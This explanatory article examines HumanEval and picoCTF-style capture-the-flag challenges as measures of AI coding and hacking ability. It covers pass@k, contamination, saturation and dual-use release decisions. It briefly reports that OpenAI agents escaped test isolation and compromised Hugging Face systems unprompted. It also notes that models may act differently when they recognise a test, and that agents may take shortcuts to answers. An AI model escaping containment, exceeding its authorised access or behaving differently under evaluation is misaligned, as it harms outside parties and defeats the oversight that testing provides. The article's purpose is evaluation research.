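# HumanEval and High-School Capture-the-Flag Challenges as Measures of AI Coding and Hacking Ability

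## Coding tests, hacking exercises and the idea of dual use

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021 to measure how well a language model writes code. High-school capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are hacking puzzles that educators write for students, who solve each one by finding a secret string of text called the flag. Researchers soon ran language models on both, and AI companies began to cite CTF results when deciding whether a new model was too dangerous to release. As of late 2026, both kinds of test are too easy for the top models, and testers have moved to simulated networks and real software.

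### Grading code by running it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that is useful to organisations short of time or expertise but cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

Code suits this kind of measurement because a computer can run it. Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded a machine-written program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues objected to this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, because many different programs can do the same job. In one of their problems, the program must add up the odd numbers that stand in even positions in a list of whole numbers. For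 the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, since Python counts positions from zero and only 5 and 7 qualify. One programmer might write a six-line loop and another a single line, and both programs would be correct even though their text barely overlaps. A single wrong character can also break a program that otherwise matches the reference. In Chen and colleagues' own results, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap.

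HumanEval grades answers with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output for a given input. One test, for example, supplies 5, 8, 7, 1 and expects 12. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. Programmers judge each other's work in much the same way, which was part of the case for the method. But the tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, so a useless program that always returned 12 would pass the example test.

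### Models that answer once, and agents

On HumanEval, a model reads a problem, writes a function and stops. Hacking usually takes repeated steps, in which a person inspects a file or a website, sees what comes back, and tries something else. To test a model on such work, researchers turn it into an agent, a language model that acts in a loop, issuing commands and reading the results. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and turns is called the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Grading an agent also involves checking the result of its actions, such as whether a reservation exists in the database after a flight-booking agent says it has booked the flight.

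An example in the same guide shows how much a test's setup can affect the score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that certain tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

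Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and doing it badly can make a score too low or too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators, warns that default settings can hide real abilities. If testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report, the score can be too high because it partly reflects the adjusting. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest untouched for the final score. The number of attempts also affects the result, so many scores are reported as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

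Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, lets a model score well on problems it could not otherwise solve. Chen and colleagues wrote all the HumanEval problems by hand for this reason, because their model's training data came from the code-sharing site GitHub, where more than ten public collections already held solutions to problems from one programming-contest site. Writing new problems prevents contamination only until the problems are published, and OpenAI published HumanEval. One alternative is to keep the test secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme, new in July 2026, that keeps its test data away from models before they are tested. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text.

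A test is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. As Anthropic notes, only the hardest tasks remain as scores approach 100%, so a large improvement in a model appears as a small rise in its score.

### Capture the flag

CTF competitions go back to DEF CON, a hacker conference, in the mid-1990s. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two formats. In "attack-defence" events, teams run live services and defend them while trying to break into other teams' services. In "Jeopardy" events, teams solve separate puzzles from a board for points. AI testers took up the Jeopardy format, which suits them because each puzzle stands alone and checking an answer means comparing two strings of text.

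Organisers place the flag where a solver should reach it only by finding and using a weakness that they built in on purpose. The puzzles usually fall into five groups:

- Web challenges present a site or online service with a security flaw that exposes something it should protect.
- Reverse engineering challenges supply a finished program without its source code, and the solver must work out what it does.
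- Binary exploitation, "pwn" in competitors' slang, concerns mistakes in the way a compiled program handles memory or logic.
- Cryptography challenges involve a secret behind a weak or badly used cipher.
- The last group is miscellaneous, and it often includes forensics, the recovery of hidden information from files, memory or network records, though many organisers list forensics separately.

A correct flag shows that the solver has the string, but not how the solver got it. Competitors publish "write-ups" of their solutions after an event, so the answer may be available online or already in a model's training data. For this reason, Xi and colleagues, who run a competition for teams using language models, required the full record of each attempt and gave no points for a correct flag without traceable steps. They argue that when people and models work together, the flag alone cannot show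 whose ability produced it.

### picoCTF and the meaning of "high-school level"

The best-known source of school-level puzzles is picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab Security and Privacy Institute created in 2013. About 6,600 students and teachers took part in the first year, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's picoCTF Seeks To Make Cybersecurity Education More Accessible*, and the university now calls it the largest high-school hacking competition in the world. It is open to middle-school, high-school and college students aged 13 or older and requires no experience, according to picoCTF's *The Competition*. The puzzles have been available year-round for practice since late 2020. The site changed its name in May 2026 (CyLab Security Academy, 2026).

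*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) calls picoCTF a practice platform of high-school level, which describes its intended audience better than its hardest puzzles. Of the 14,286 people who entered the 2026 competition, 4,338 were in middle or high school, according to *Skill or Shortcut?*, a white paper from the organisers (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The puzzles range from beginner exercises to problems that most entrants failed to solve. Before 2026, hard challenges had an average solve rate of 5 to 7%. While congratulating the 2024 winners, picoCTF's founder, David Brumley, told them, "This isn't a high school hacking competition." Because the difficulty varies so much, an AI's score on picoCTF tasks is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the testers picked.

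The competition has since saturated for people too. In 2026 the top fifty teams all solved every challenge and finished with identical scores, so the organisers ranked them by speed. The median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes, from around 40 in the two previous years. Kearns and colleagues attribute this mainly to AI assistance. They found that easier puzzles, leaked flags and a more talented intake did not fit the pattern, although the platform cannot directly monitor the tools entrants use. They conclude that a high placing now reflects efficient execution, including automation, and is no longer good evidence that the entrant understands the solution. This weakens any comparison between a model and "a high-school competitor", since recent human results probably include a good deal of AI work.

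### Why anyone wants a number before release

A dual-use capability is one that serves defenders and attackers alike. Security work involves many of them. Someone who finds a dangerous mistake in a program can repair it, report it or exploit it, and most of the work, which is reading the program closely enough to find the mistake, is the same in each case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that AI helps defenders find and fix weaknesses on a scale that was impossible before, and that the same abilities help criminals steal credentials and speed up attacks. Ordinary programming skill is also dual-use because attackers write software too, so a developer cannot simply leave the dangerous part out of a good coding model.

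A developer can decide how to release a model. It can train the model to refuse some requests, watch for abuse, restrict access or wait. Developers have to make these choices before any harm occurs, so they need evidence of what the model can do before they release it. They need it most for models that anyone can download. In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Heckel (2024) points out that users can quickly strip the safety training from such a model and that nobody can monitor what they do with it afterwards. Heckel also explains that cyber risk stood out among the dangers that led governments to found AI safety institutes because an attack can damage physical infrastructure and the attacker needs no laboratory. Companies also wrote safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires extra safeguards. To apply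 these policies, they need some way to tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

Governments are still working out what to measure. In August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached other companies, the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking ability. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official would not immediately say which metrics the government would use. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished the following month.

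### Three inferences from a score

A CTF score is the number of puzzles solved. People make three inferences to get from that score to a decision about release, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Evaluators infer a skill from performance on the tasks. This inference depends on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. Contamination undermines it, and so do shortcuts, as when an agent looks up the answer online or finds a solution file left in the test environment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also cautions that automatic grading draws evaluators towards tasks a machine can score. Much security work doesn't produce a result as easy to check as a flag. Low scores need as much scrutiny as high ones. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails a task on every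 one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

These tests are least useful for inferring how much harm a person could do with a model's skill, because harm also depends on the attacker's other resources and on the state of the target. Heckel gives the example of Conficker, a worm that built a vast network of hijacked Windows computers through a flaw for which a fix already existed. Nearly a third of the vulnerable systems were still exposed, so the attack relied on poor maintenance rather than a great discovery. Criminals can also rent ransomware or pirate commercial hacking tools, so what matters is how much a model adds to these resources. It might add a lot for a beginner and almost nothing for a professional. A count of solved puzzles can't measure that difference. Measuring it takes an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet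 search.

Evaluators also use laboratory results to infer how a deployed model will behave, which raises the question of external validity. The results can overstate what the public version will do, because testers often switch off safeguards to measure full ability and the public version may refuse the same tasks. They can also understate it, because outsiders may build a better harness or pay for more attempts. Cues that a model is being evaluated can change its behaviour, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Test environments may also fail to contain the model. During internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

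## HumanEval: 164 Python problems and the pass@k score

OpenAI built HumanEval to test Codex, a family of GPT language models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Chen and colleagues described both in July 2021. They had trained the models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. A separate production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Users of such a tool need code that works, and BLEU, the text-overlap score discussed earlier, was a poor measure of whether code works.

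BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*, point out that just renaming a program's variables and functions can therefore lower its BLEU score. Other researchers, working on turning pseudocode into code and on translating between programming languages, had already graded programs by running them. The OpenAI team argued for grading code written from an English description this way too.

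Running code that nobody has read is a security risk, so the team ran Codex's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept them from changing the host computer or reaching the network. OpenAI disabled the line of code that executes programs in *human-eval*, its public software for running the test, so that users would read a warning before turning it on.

### What one problem contains

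OpenAI's dataset card for HumanEval lists five fields for each problem: an identifier, the prompt, a reference solution, the tests, and the name of the function to call. The prompt consists of a signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a docstring (an English description, usually with an example or two). The model has to write the rest of the function without seeing the reference solution or the tests. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

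Chen and colleagues printed three problems of increasing difficulty, with the chance that a single answer from Codex-12B, the 12-billion-parameter model, would pass:

- The first problem is to add one to every number in a list. Codex-12B had a 0.9 chance of solving it.
- The second is the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, described in the previous section. The chance was 0.17.
- The third is to undo a simple scrambling of text. The prompt includes a function that cuts the text into groups of three characters and moves the first character of each group to the end, and the model must write the function that reverses this. The chance was 0.005, or one in 200.

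An appendix shows eight Codex answers to each of eight randomly chosen problems. One problem is to decide whether a number is prime, and three of its eight answers are correct. One of the five failures is a placeholder that leaves the function unwritten. The other four treat 1 as prime, although the docstring gives 1 as an example of a number that is not. They look much like correct programs, but running them on the input 1 exposes the mistake.

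Chen and colleagues acknowledged that writing the problems by hand did not guarantee that they were new. Testing whether a number is prime, for example, is a standard exercise however it is worded. OpenAI also warned on the dataset card that later collections of GitHub code would probably include HumanEval itself, and contamination became one of the main objections to the benchmark.

### How pass@k works

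A language model generates its output partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Pass@k accounts for this by allowing k attempts at each problem. The simplest way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes. The resulting score varies a good deal from run to run because each problem is counted only as solved or unsolved.

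Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of programs, n, for each problem and counted how many passed, c. They used n = 200, which means 32,800 programs for the whole benchmark. For each problem they then calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and averaged the results over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of all the possible sets of k programs, C(n − c, k) contain nothing but failures, so the fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen set has no working program in it. If there are fewer than k failures altogether, every set contains a success and the problem scores 1.

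Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem, two pass, and a tester wants to estimate pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of those choices contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778.

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. If p is the model's true chance of passing on one attempt, then any particular set of k programs amounts to k independent attempts and has a (1 − p)^k chance of containing only failures. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible sets that contain only failures, so its expected value is the average of these equal chances, which is also (1 − p)^k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the true pass@k.

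Chen and colleagues reached the same result by algebra. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the fraction is the sum, for i from 0 to n − k, of

[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i).

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which add up to 1.

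Treating the share of programs that passed, c/n, as the true chance of passing and calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)^k tends to underestimate pass@k. In the example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.672, which is exactly right if the model's true chance is 0.2. But the tester doesn't know the true chance, and the number of passes changes from run to run. A model with a true chance of 0.2 will fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, pass once about 27% of the time, pass twice about 30% of the time, and so on. Averaged over all these outcomes, the shortcut gives 0.594, while the unbiased formula gives the true figure of 0.672.

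The shortcut's error shrinks as testers draw more samples, so two laboratories could report different scores for the same model just because one drew more. Chen and colleagues found that some error remained even when the number of samples was more than five times k. No unbiased estimate exists with fewer than k samples, and OpenAI's software doesn't report pass@k in that case.

A reader can't calculate pass@10 from pass@1 alone, because problems differ in difficulty. Codex-12B passed on 28.8% of single attempts. If it had a 28.8% chance on every problem, ten attempts would solve about 97% of them, but its measured pass@10 was 46.8%. Extra attempts add little on easy problems and rarely solve the hardest ones. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty lowers the chance of getting at least one success over repeated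 attempts. For example, the model's chance of solving the third sample problem is 0.005 per attempt, so a hundred independent attempts would all fail about 60% of the time.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) questions whether pass@k is a good way to rank models. It proposes estimating each model's underlying success rate with a range of uncertainty, and advises against declaring a winner when two ranges overlap. The paper compared eleven models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem. On one set, pass@k rankings took about 70 attempts on average to settle into their final order, against about 44 for the proposed method. On two others, the pass@k rankings often never settled. The test somewhat favoured the proposed method, because the final order was based on average accuracy and, with no prior information, the method ranks models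 in the same order as average accuracy. Pass@k instead rewards a model for a single success among several failures. The advice about uncertainty still applies to HumanEval, where one problem is worth 0.6 of a percentage point.

### Codex's first scores

GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from 2020, solved none of the problems. The table compares the Codex models with other systems of the time.

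| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tabnine (largest free version) | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | 37.7% | 77.5% |

Tabnine was a commercial autocomplete tool. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were freely available models whose training data was about 8% GitHub code. Where the paper gives more than one figure, the table uses the headline one; the detailed results list 11.6% for GPT-J and 72.3% for Codex with 100 attempts. The smaller Codex model in the table roughly matched GPT-J with a twentieth of the parameters, so training on code made far more difference than size. Starting from GPT-3, which had already learned English, made Codex's training faster but did not improve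 its final results. Chen and colleagues found the lack of improvement surprising and suggested that the code dataset might be so large that the head start no longer mattered.

Codex-S had extra training on problems that resembled HumanEval. Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from programming-contest and interview-practice websites, and about 40,000 more from functions in open-source projects. To remove faulty ones, they had Codex-12B attempt each problem 100 times and discarded any that it never solved. Across model sizes, the extra training raised pass@1 by an average of 6.5 percentage points and pass@100 by 15.1. They had expected a gain because ordinary GitHub files contain much besides short standalone functions. A HumanEval score therefore partly reflects how closely a model's training matches the format of the test.

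The same model did much worse on APPS, a benchmark of contest-style problems that other researchers had recently published. With one attempt per problem, Codex-12B solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level ones. APPS problems require a whole program that reads input and prints output, a format OpenAI had not trained Codex on.

### Picking the right answer out of a hundred

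The 77.5% for Codex-S is more than twice its single-attempt score, but a user who asks for 100 programs gets that benefit only if someone or something can find one that works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model gets when an oracle that already knows the unit tests picks its best answer. A programmer using autocomplete has no such tests and doesn't want to read 100 suggestions.

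The researchers therefore also measured the score when a single program must be chosen without running the tests. The best method they tried was to pick the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token (a short piece of text). Choosing from 100 programs this way raised Codex-S's score from 37.7% to 44.5%. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 programs was correct, but in the remaining 33 percentage points there was no reliable sign of which one.

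The best temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, also depended on the number of attempts. For a mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. Variety helps with pass@100 because one correct answer is enough, even if the other 99 are wrong.

The same gap appears in models other than Codex. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising towards 100% as the number of samples grew. Every method it tested for choosing an answer, including a majority vote and a second model trained to score solutions, levelled off before 100 samples. A majority vote cannot benefit from a rare correct answer, because it picks the most common answer. Bay and Yearick add that when the most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

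A wrong program can still pass HumanEval's unit tests. To measure the effect of this, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models resample until a program passed the original tests, then checked it against a later and much larger set. Weaker models had a higher share of programs that passed the first set and failed the second. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. When the researchers subtracted points for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

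How well pass@100 measures practical ability therefore depends on how easy it is to check the candidates. A person who can test all of them easily and safely can achieve nearly the pass@100 score in practice, while pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who must act on one answer.

### Malware and insecure code

The 2021 paper also contains an early assessment of whether a coding model could help criminals. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". They reached this conclusion by running experiments separate from HumanEval, discussing possible misuse with professional threat analysts, and watching online forums for signs that people were already using language models for cybercrime. They found enthusiasm for coding models on the forums but no mention of malware.

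In the experiments, Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could write parts of them. It easily produced code that encrypts every file in a folder, which is useful in both ransomware and ordinary backup software. It was worse at finding security flaws than even basic tools that scan for known patterns, and no better than a general language model at writing phishing messages. Chen and colleagues saw one possible exception to their reassuring conclusion: because the model writes the same program differently each time, a more capable successor might help attackers produce malware that changes its form to avoid detection. They also expected sufficiently capable models to become very good at finding flaws that depend on a program's purpose, which pattern-based scanners miss, and they called for continued testing.

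Chen and colleagues found a more immediate problem in the code that Codex wrote for honest users. They asked models of several sizes to set up standard encryption and collected about 30,000 samples. They counted a sample as clearly insecure if its key was shorter than the accepted minimum or if it used an encryption mode that experts advise against. The models often produced such code, and larger models were not reliably better. The researchers suggested that the models had learned insecure practices from public code.

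In a related experiment, the researchers wrote subtly faulty solutions to 30 of the HumanEval problems and placed three of them in the prompt ahead of a new problem. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after three correct solutions, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Because the model could do better on the same problems, the team classed this as misalignment, meaning that the model could do what the user wanted but did something else.

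*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of OpenAI's risk assessment. It rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, as industries such as aviation do. In one example, a hostile group uses Codex to help build a weapons system. This falls into the most severe category but the least likely one, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. In another, Codex suggests code with security holes to a programmer whose own code already contains bugs. This is less severe but "probable", which puts it in the band that calls for immediate correction. The proposed controls, which include security-scanning tools and further training, would lower it one band. For the weapons scenario, the controls include repeated testing of the model's abilities, since the low rating would no longer hold if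 those abilities grew.

### Forecasting GPT-4's pass rate

Two years later, OpenAI used HumanEval to test whether it could predict a model's abilities before finishing the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

The company measured pass rates for these smaller models, fitted a curve to them and extended it to GPT-4's scale. The curve had the form

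−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the computing power used in training and the average runs over problems. The constants α and k come from the fit, and this k has nothing to do with the number of attempts in pass@k. The left-hand side is zero for a model that always passes and grows as pass rates fall. To take invented numbers, a value of 2.3 corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10%. If a certain multiple of computing power halves that value, the pass rate rises to about 32%, and the same multiple again raises it to about 56%.

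The logarithm is undefined for a pass rate of zero, and very low pass rates take a huge number of samples to estimate, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and it recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report graphs the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result was very close to the curve. OpenAI says the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 scored 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

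OpenAI said this mattered for safety because developers can make better decisions about safeguards and release if they know before training roughly what a model will be able to do. The company said it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before future large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

The result supports that plan for skills that small models already have to some degree. Safety forecasts are most valuable for abilities that small models lack and a large model suddenly has, and the 15 excluded problems were HumanEval's closest example. OpenAI assumed that the same relationship held for those problems but could not check. It also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task where larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders could not repeat the forecast because OpenAI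 disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor the computing power used to train it.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar formula on school and competition mathematics problems, using Pythia, a family of open models with published training details. They withheld the largest model's score and predicted it from the smaller models' scores. The predictions were reliable only when the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the largest model's computing power. For pass rates over 10,000 attempts, the factor was closer to 30. OpenAI had forecast across a factor of 1,000. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or OpenAI's selection of problems. Still, one successful forecast on HumanEval is weak evidence that developers can predict other skills across the same gap in computing power.

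### What the problems leave out

HumanEval measures whether a model can write a short, self-contained function from a complete description. Chen and colleagues compared some of the problems to easy programming interview questions. They expected a strong student finishing an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex-12B did.

Codex failed more often as instructions got longer. The researchers made artificial problems by chaining simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can carry out two such steps can normally carry out ten. Khlaaf and colleagues found that Codex struggled once a task involved four or more variables that depended on each other, and that it failed all their tests of programs that do several things at once.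 It also struggled when a solution had to span several modules, the separate parts of a large program. Almost no HumanEval problem would have revealed the weaknesses with simultaneous tasks and multiple modules, because each problem asks for a single function.

Professional programmers also spend much of their time on existing code. They have to find their way around it, work out why it fails and change one part without breaking another. Chen and colleagues suggested that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes approximates how programmers try things and fix bugs. The resemblance is loose because each new sample starts from scratch, while a programmer uses the error to fix the code.

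The docstring also specifies what the program should do, so the model doesn't have to decide. A client who asks for a booking system has not said what should happen when two people want the same seat, and somebody has to notice this and choose. Khlaaf and colleagues argued that evaluators should grade coding models by how complex and abstract their instructions are, since a high-level request forces the model to work out the detailed requirements itself. Their own tests of this kind needed an expert to interpret the results, which makes them much harder to repeat than unit tests.

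HumanEval's tests do not check security either. Their inputs all come from someone who wants the program to work, whereas an attacker chooses inputs the programmer did not expect. A function that creates encryption keys could pass a test that checks only the key's type and still produce keys that are too short to be safe.

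## Why HumanEval no longer separates strong models

Codex-12B solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on single attempts in July 2021, and OpenAI reported 67.0% for GPT-4 in March 2023. A year later the top scores had passed 90%. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, 2024) lists 92% for Mistral Large, 90% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the paper, every major announcement of a strong coding model in 2023 and 2024 included a score on HumanEval, MBPP (a similar set of short Python problems) or both. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting scores on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects.

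The scores in this series are not strictly comparable. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured GPT-4 at 88.4%, more than 20 points above OpenAI's figure from earlier the same year, and Matton and colleagues list it at 82%. GPT-4 had several versions, and testers prompt models differently. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, ran 14 models on HumanEval ten times each, and their scores averaged about 84% of the published ones. The models still ranked in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.989 between the old and new scores. Some failures came from missing imports, mixed indentation styles or stray text after the function, which have little to do with programming skill. Simple rules that repaired these three errors raised pass@1 by an average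 of 7.5% on HumanEval and MBPP.

Testers who standardise their prompts and clean up the output still face weak unit tests, answers that have spread through training data, and too few problems that strong models fail.

### Wrong programs that pass

One HumanEval problem is to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. Liu and colleagues show a ChatGPT answer that sorts the shared elements and then converts them to a set, a Python collection that does not keep its contents in order. The program passed the original tests because the elements happened to come out sorted on those inputs, but they came out unsorted on the list 6, 8, 1.

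To find more mistakes like this, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that writes extra tests automatically. For each problem, it prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing inputs to generate difficult new ones, which yields about 30. It then makes small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. Some of the new inputs are invalid, such as a negative number where only positive ones make sense, so the team wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the problems, and the tool discards any input that violates them. To grade a model's program, EvalPlus runs it and a reference solution on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems with an average of 764 tests each.

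Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. The extra tests cut pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, relative to the original scores. For example, the open model CodeGen-16B fell from 32.9% to 26.8%, a loss of 6.1 percentage points, or 18.5% of its original score. The table shows four of the strongest models, each with one answer per problem.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
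| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 71.3% | 67.1% |

On the original tests, ChatGPT tied with one of two open CodeLlama models, WizardCoder and Phind, and beat the other. On HumanEval+, it came behind both. Liu and colleagues present this as a correction to the ranking, but WizardCoder beat ChatGPT by only two problems and Phind beat it by six. The evidence that HumanEval overstated almost every model's score is much stronger than the evidence for any new ranking.

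The choice of tests affected GPT-4's score more than their number did. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its result on the full set. When they picked tests only to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Its score fell to 78.7% when they picked tests that had already exposed wrong programs from other models, so different models evidently make many of the same mistakes.

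The researchers also found defects in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because of missing brackets. None of the original tests uses such a date, so a model's program with the same bug would pass. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions for HumanEval+.

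### Answers in the training data

HumanEval has been public since 2021, and programmers have copied it widely. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for each of the 164 prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Developers who train on GitHub code therefore have to filter the problems out, and the usual filters look for stretches of identical text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's check, which counted any match of 50 characters, found 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data.

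Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, measured how many of HumanEval's reference solutions appear in two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack. They scored each solution's textual similarity to the code at every position in a collection, then checked the 500 closest matches with a plagiarism detector made for programming courses, which ignores changes such as renamed variables. By this method, 12.2% of the solutions had a perfect match in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack, even though the Stack's makers had already tried to remove HumanEval.

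Riddell and colleagues then dropped the matched problems and recalculated the scores of models trained on each collection. StarCoderBase fell from 30.5% to 22.6%, CodeGen-NL from 14.6% to 8.3%, and Pythia from 9.8% to 4.2%, which left their order unchanged.

These falls do not show how much the models had memorised, because the matched problems may also have been easier. A short, obvious function is likely to appear somewhere in a huge collection of code, and a model is likely to write it correctly even without having seen it. The researchers could separate the two explanations on MBPP, because CodeGen-NL's training data contained only 2 of the 104 problems that StarCoderBase had seen. CodeGen-NL scored 11.5% on those 104 problems and 19.6% on MBPP as a whole, so the problems were not easy, and StarCoderBase's high score on them probably came from exposure. The same comparison is less informative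 on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems in the Pile were also in the Stack.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of exposure directly by training models on disguised copies of the benchmark. They had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems and solutions with different names, styles and methods until a standard text-matching filter no longer detected them. Training on the rewritten Python raised the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama's score from 36.0% to 81.1%, above OpenAI's figure for GPT-4. Training on solutions translated into C raised it to 48.2%, and training on translations into five languages, including C, to 67.1%. This is an extreme case, because the researchers deliberately trained on the whole test, but it shows that contamination can give a fairly weak model a leading score without the usual filter detecting it.

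Yang and colleagues looked for disguised copies in real training data by searching for the closest matches to each problem and asking GPT-4 whether each pair was the same problem. They found matches for 18.9% of HumanEval in a sample of the Stack, 8.5% in a sample of RedPajama (a large open collection), and 12.8% in CodeAlpaca (a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model). Such matches can arise without anyone copying the benchmark. One in CodeAlpaca asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise any introductory course might include.

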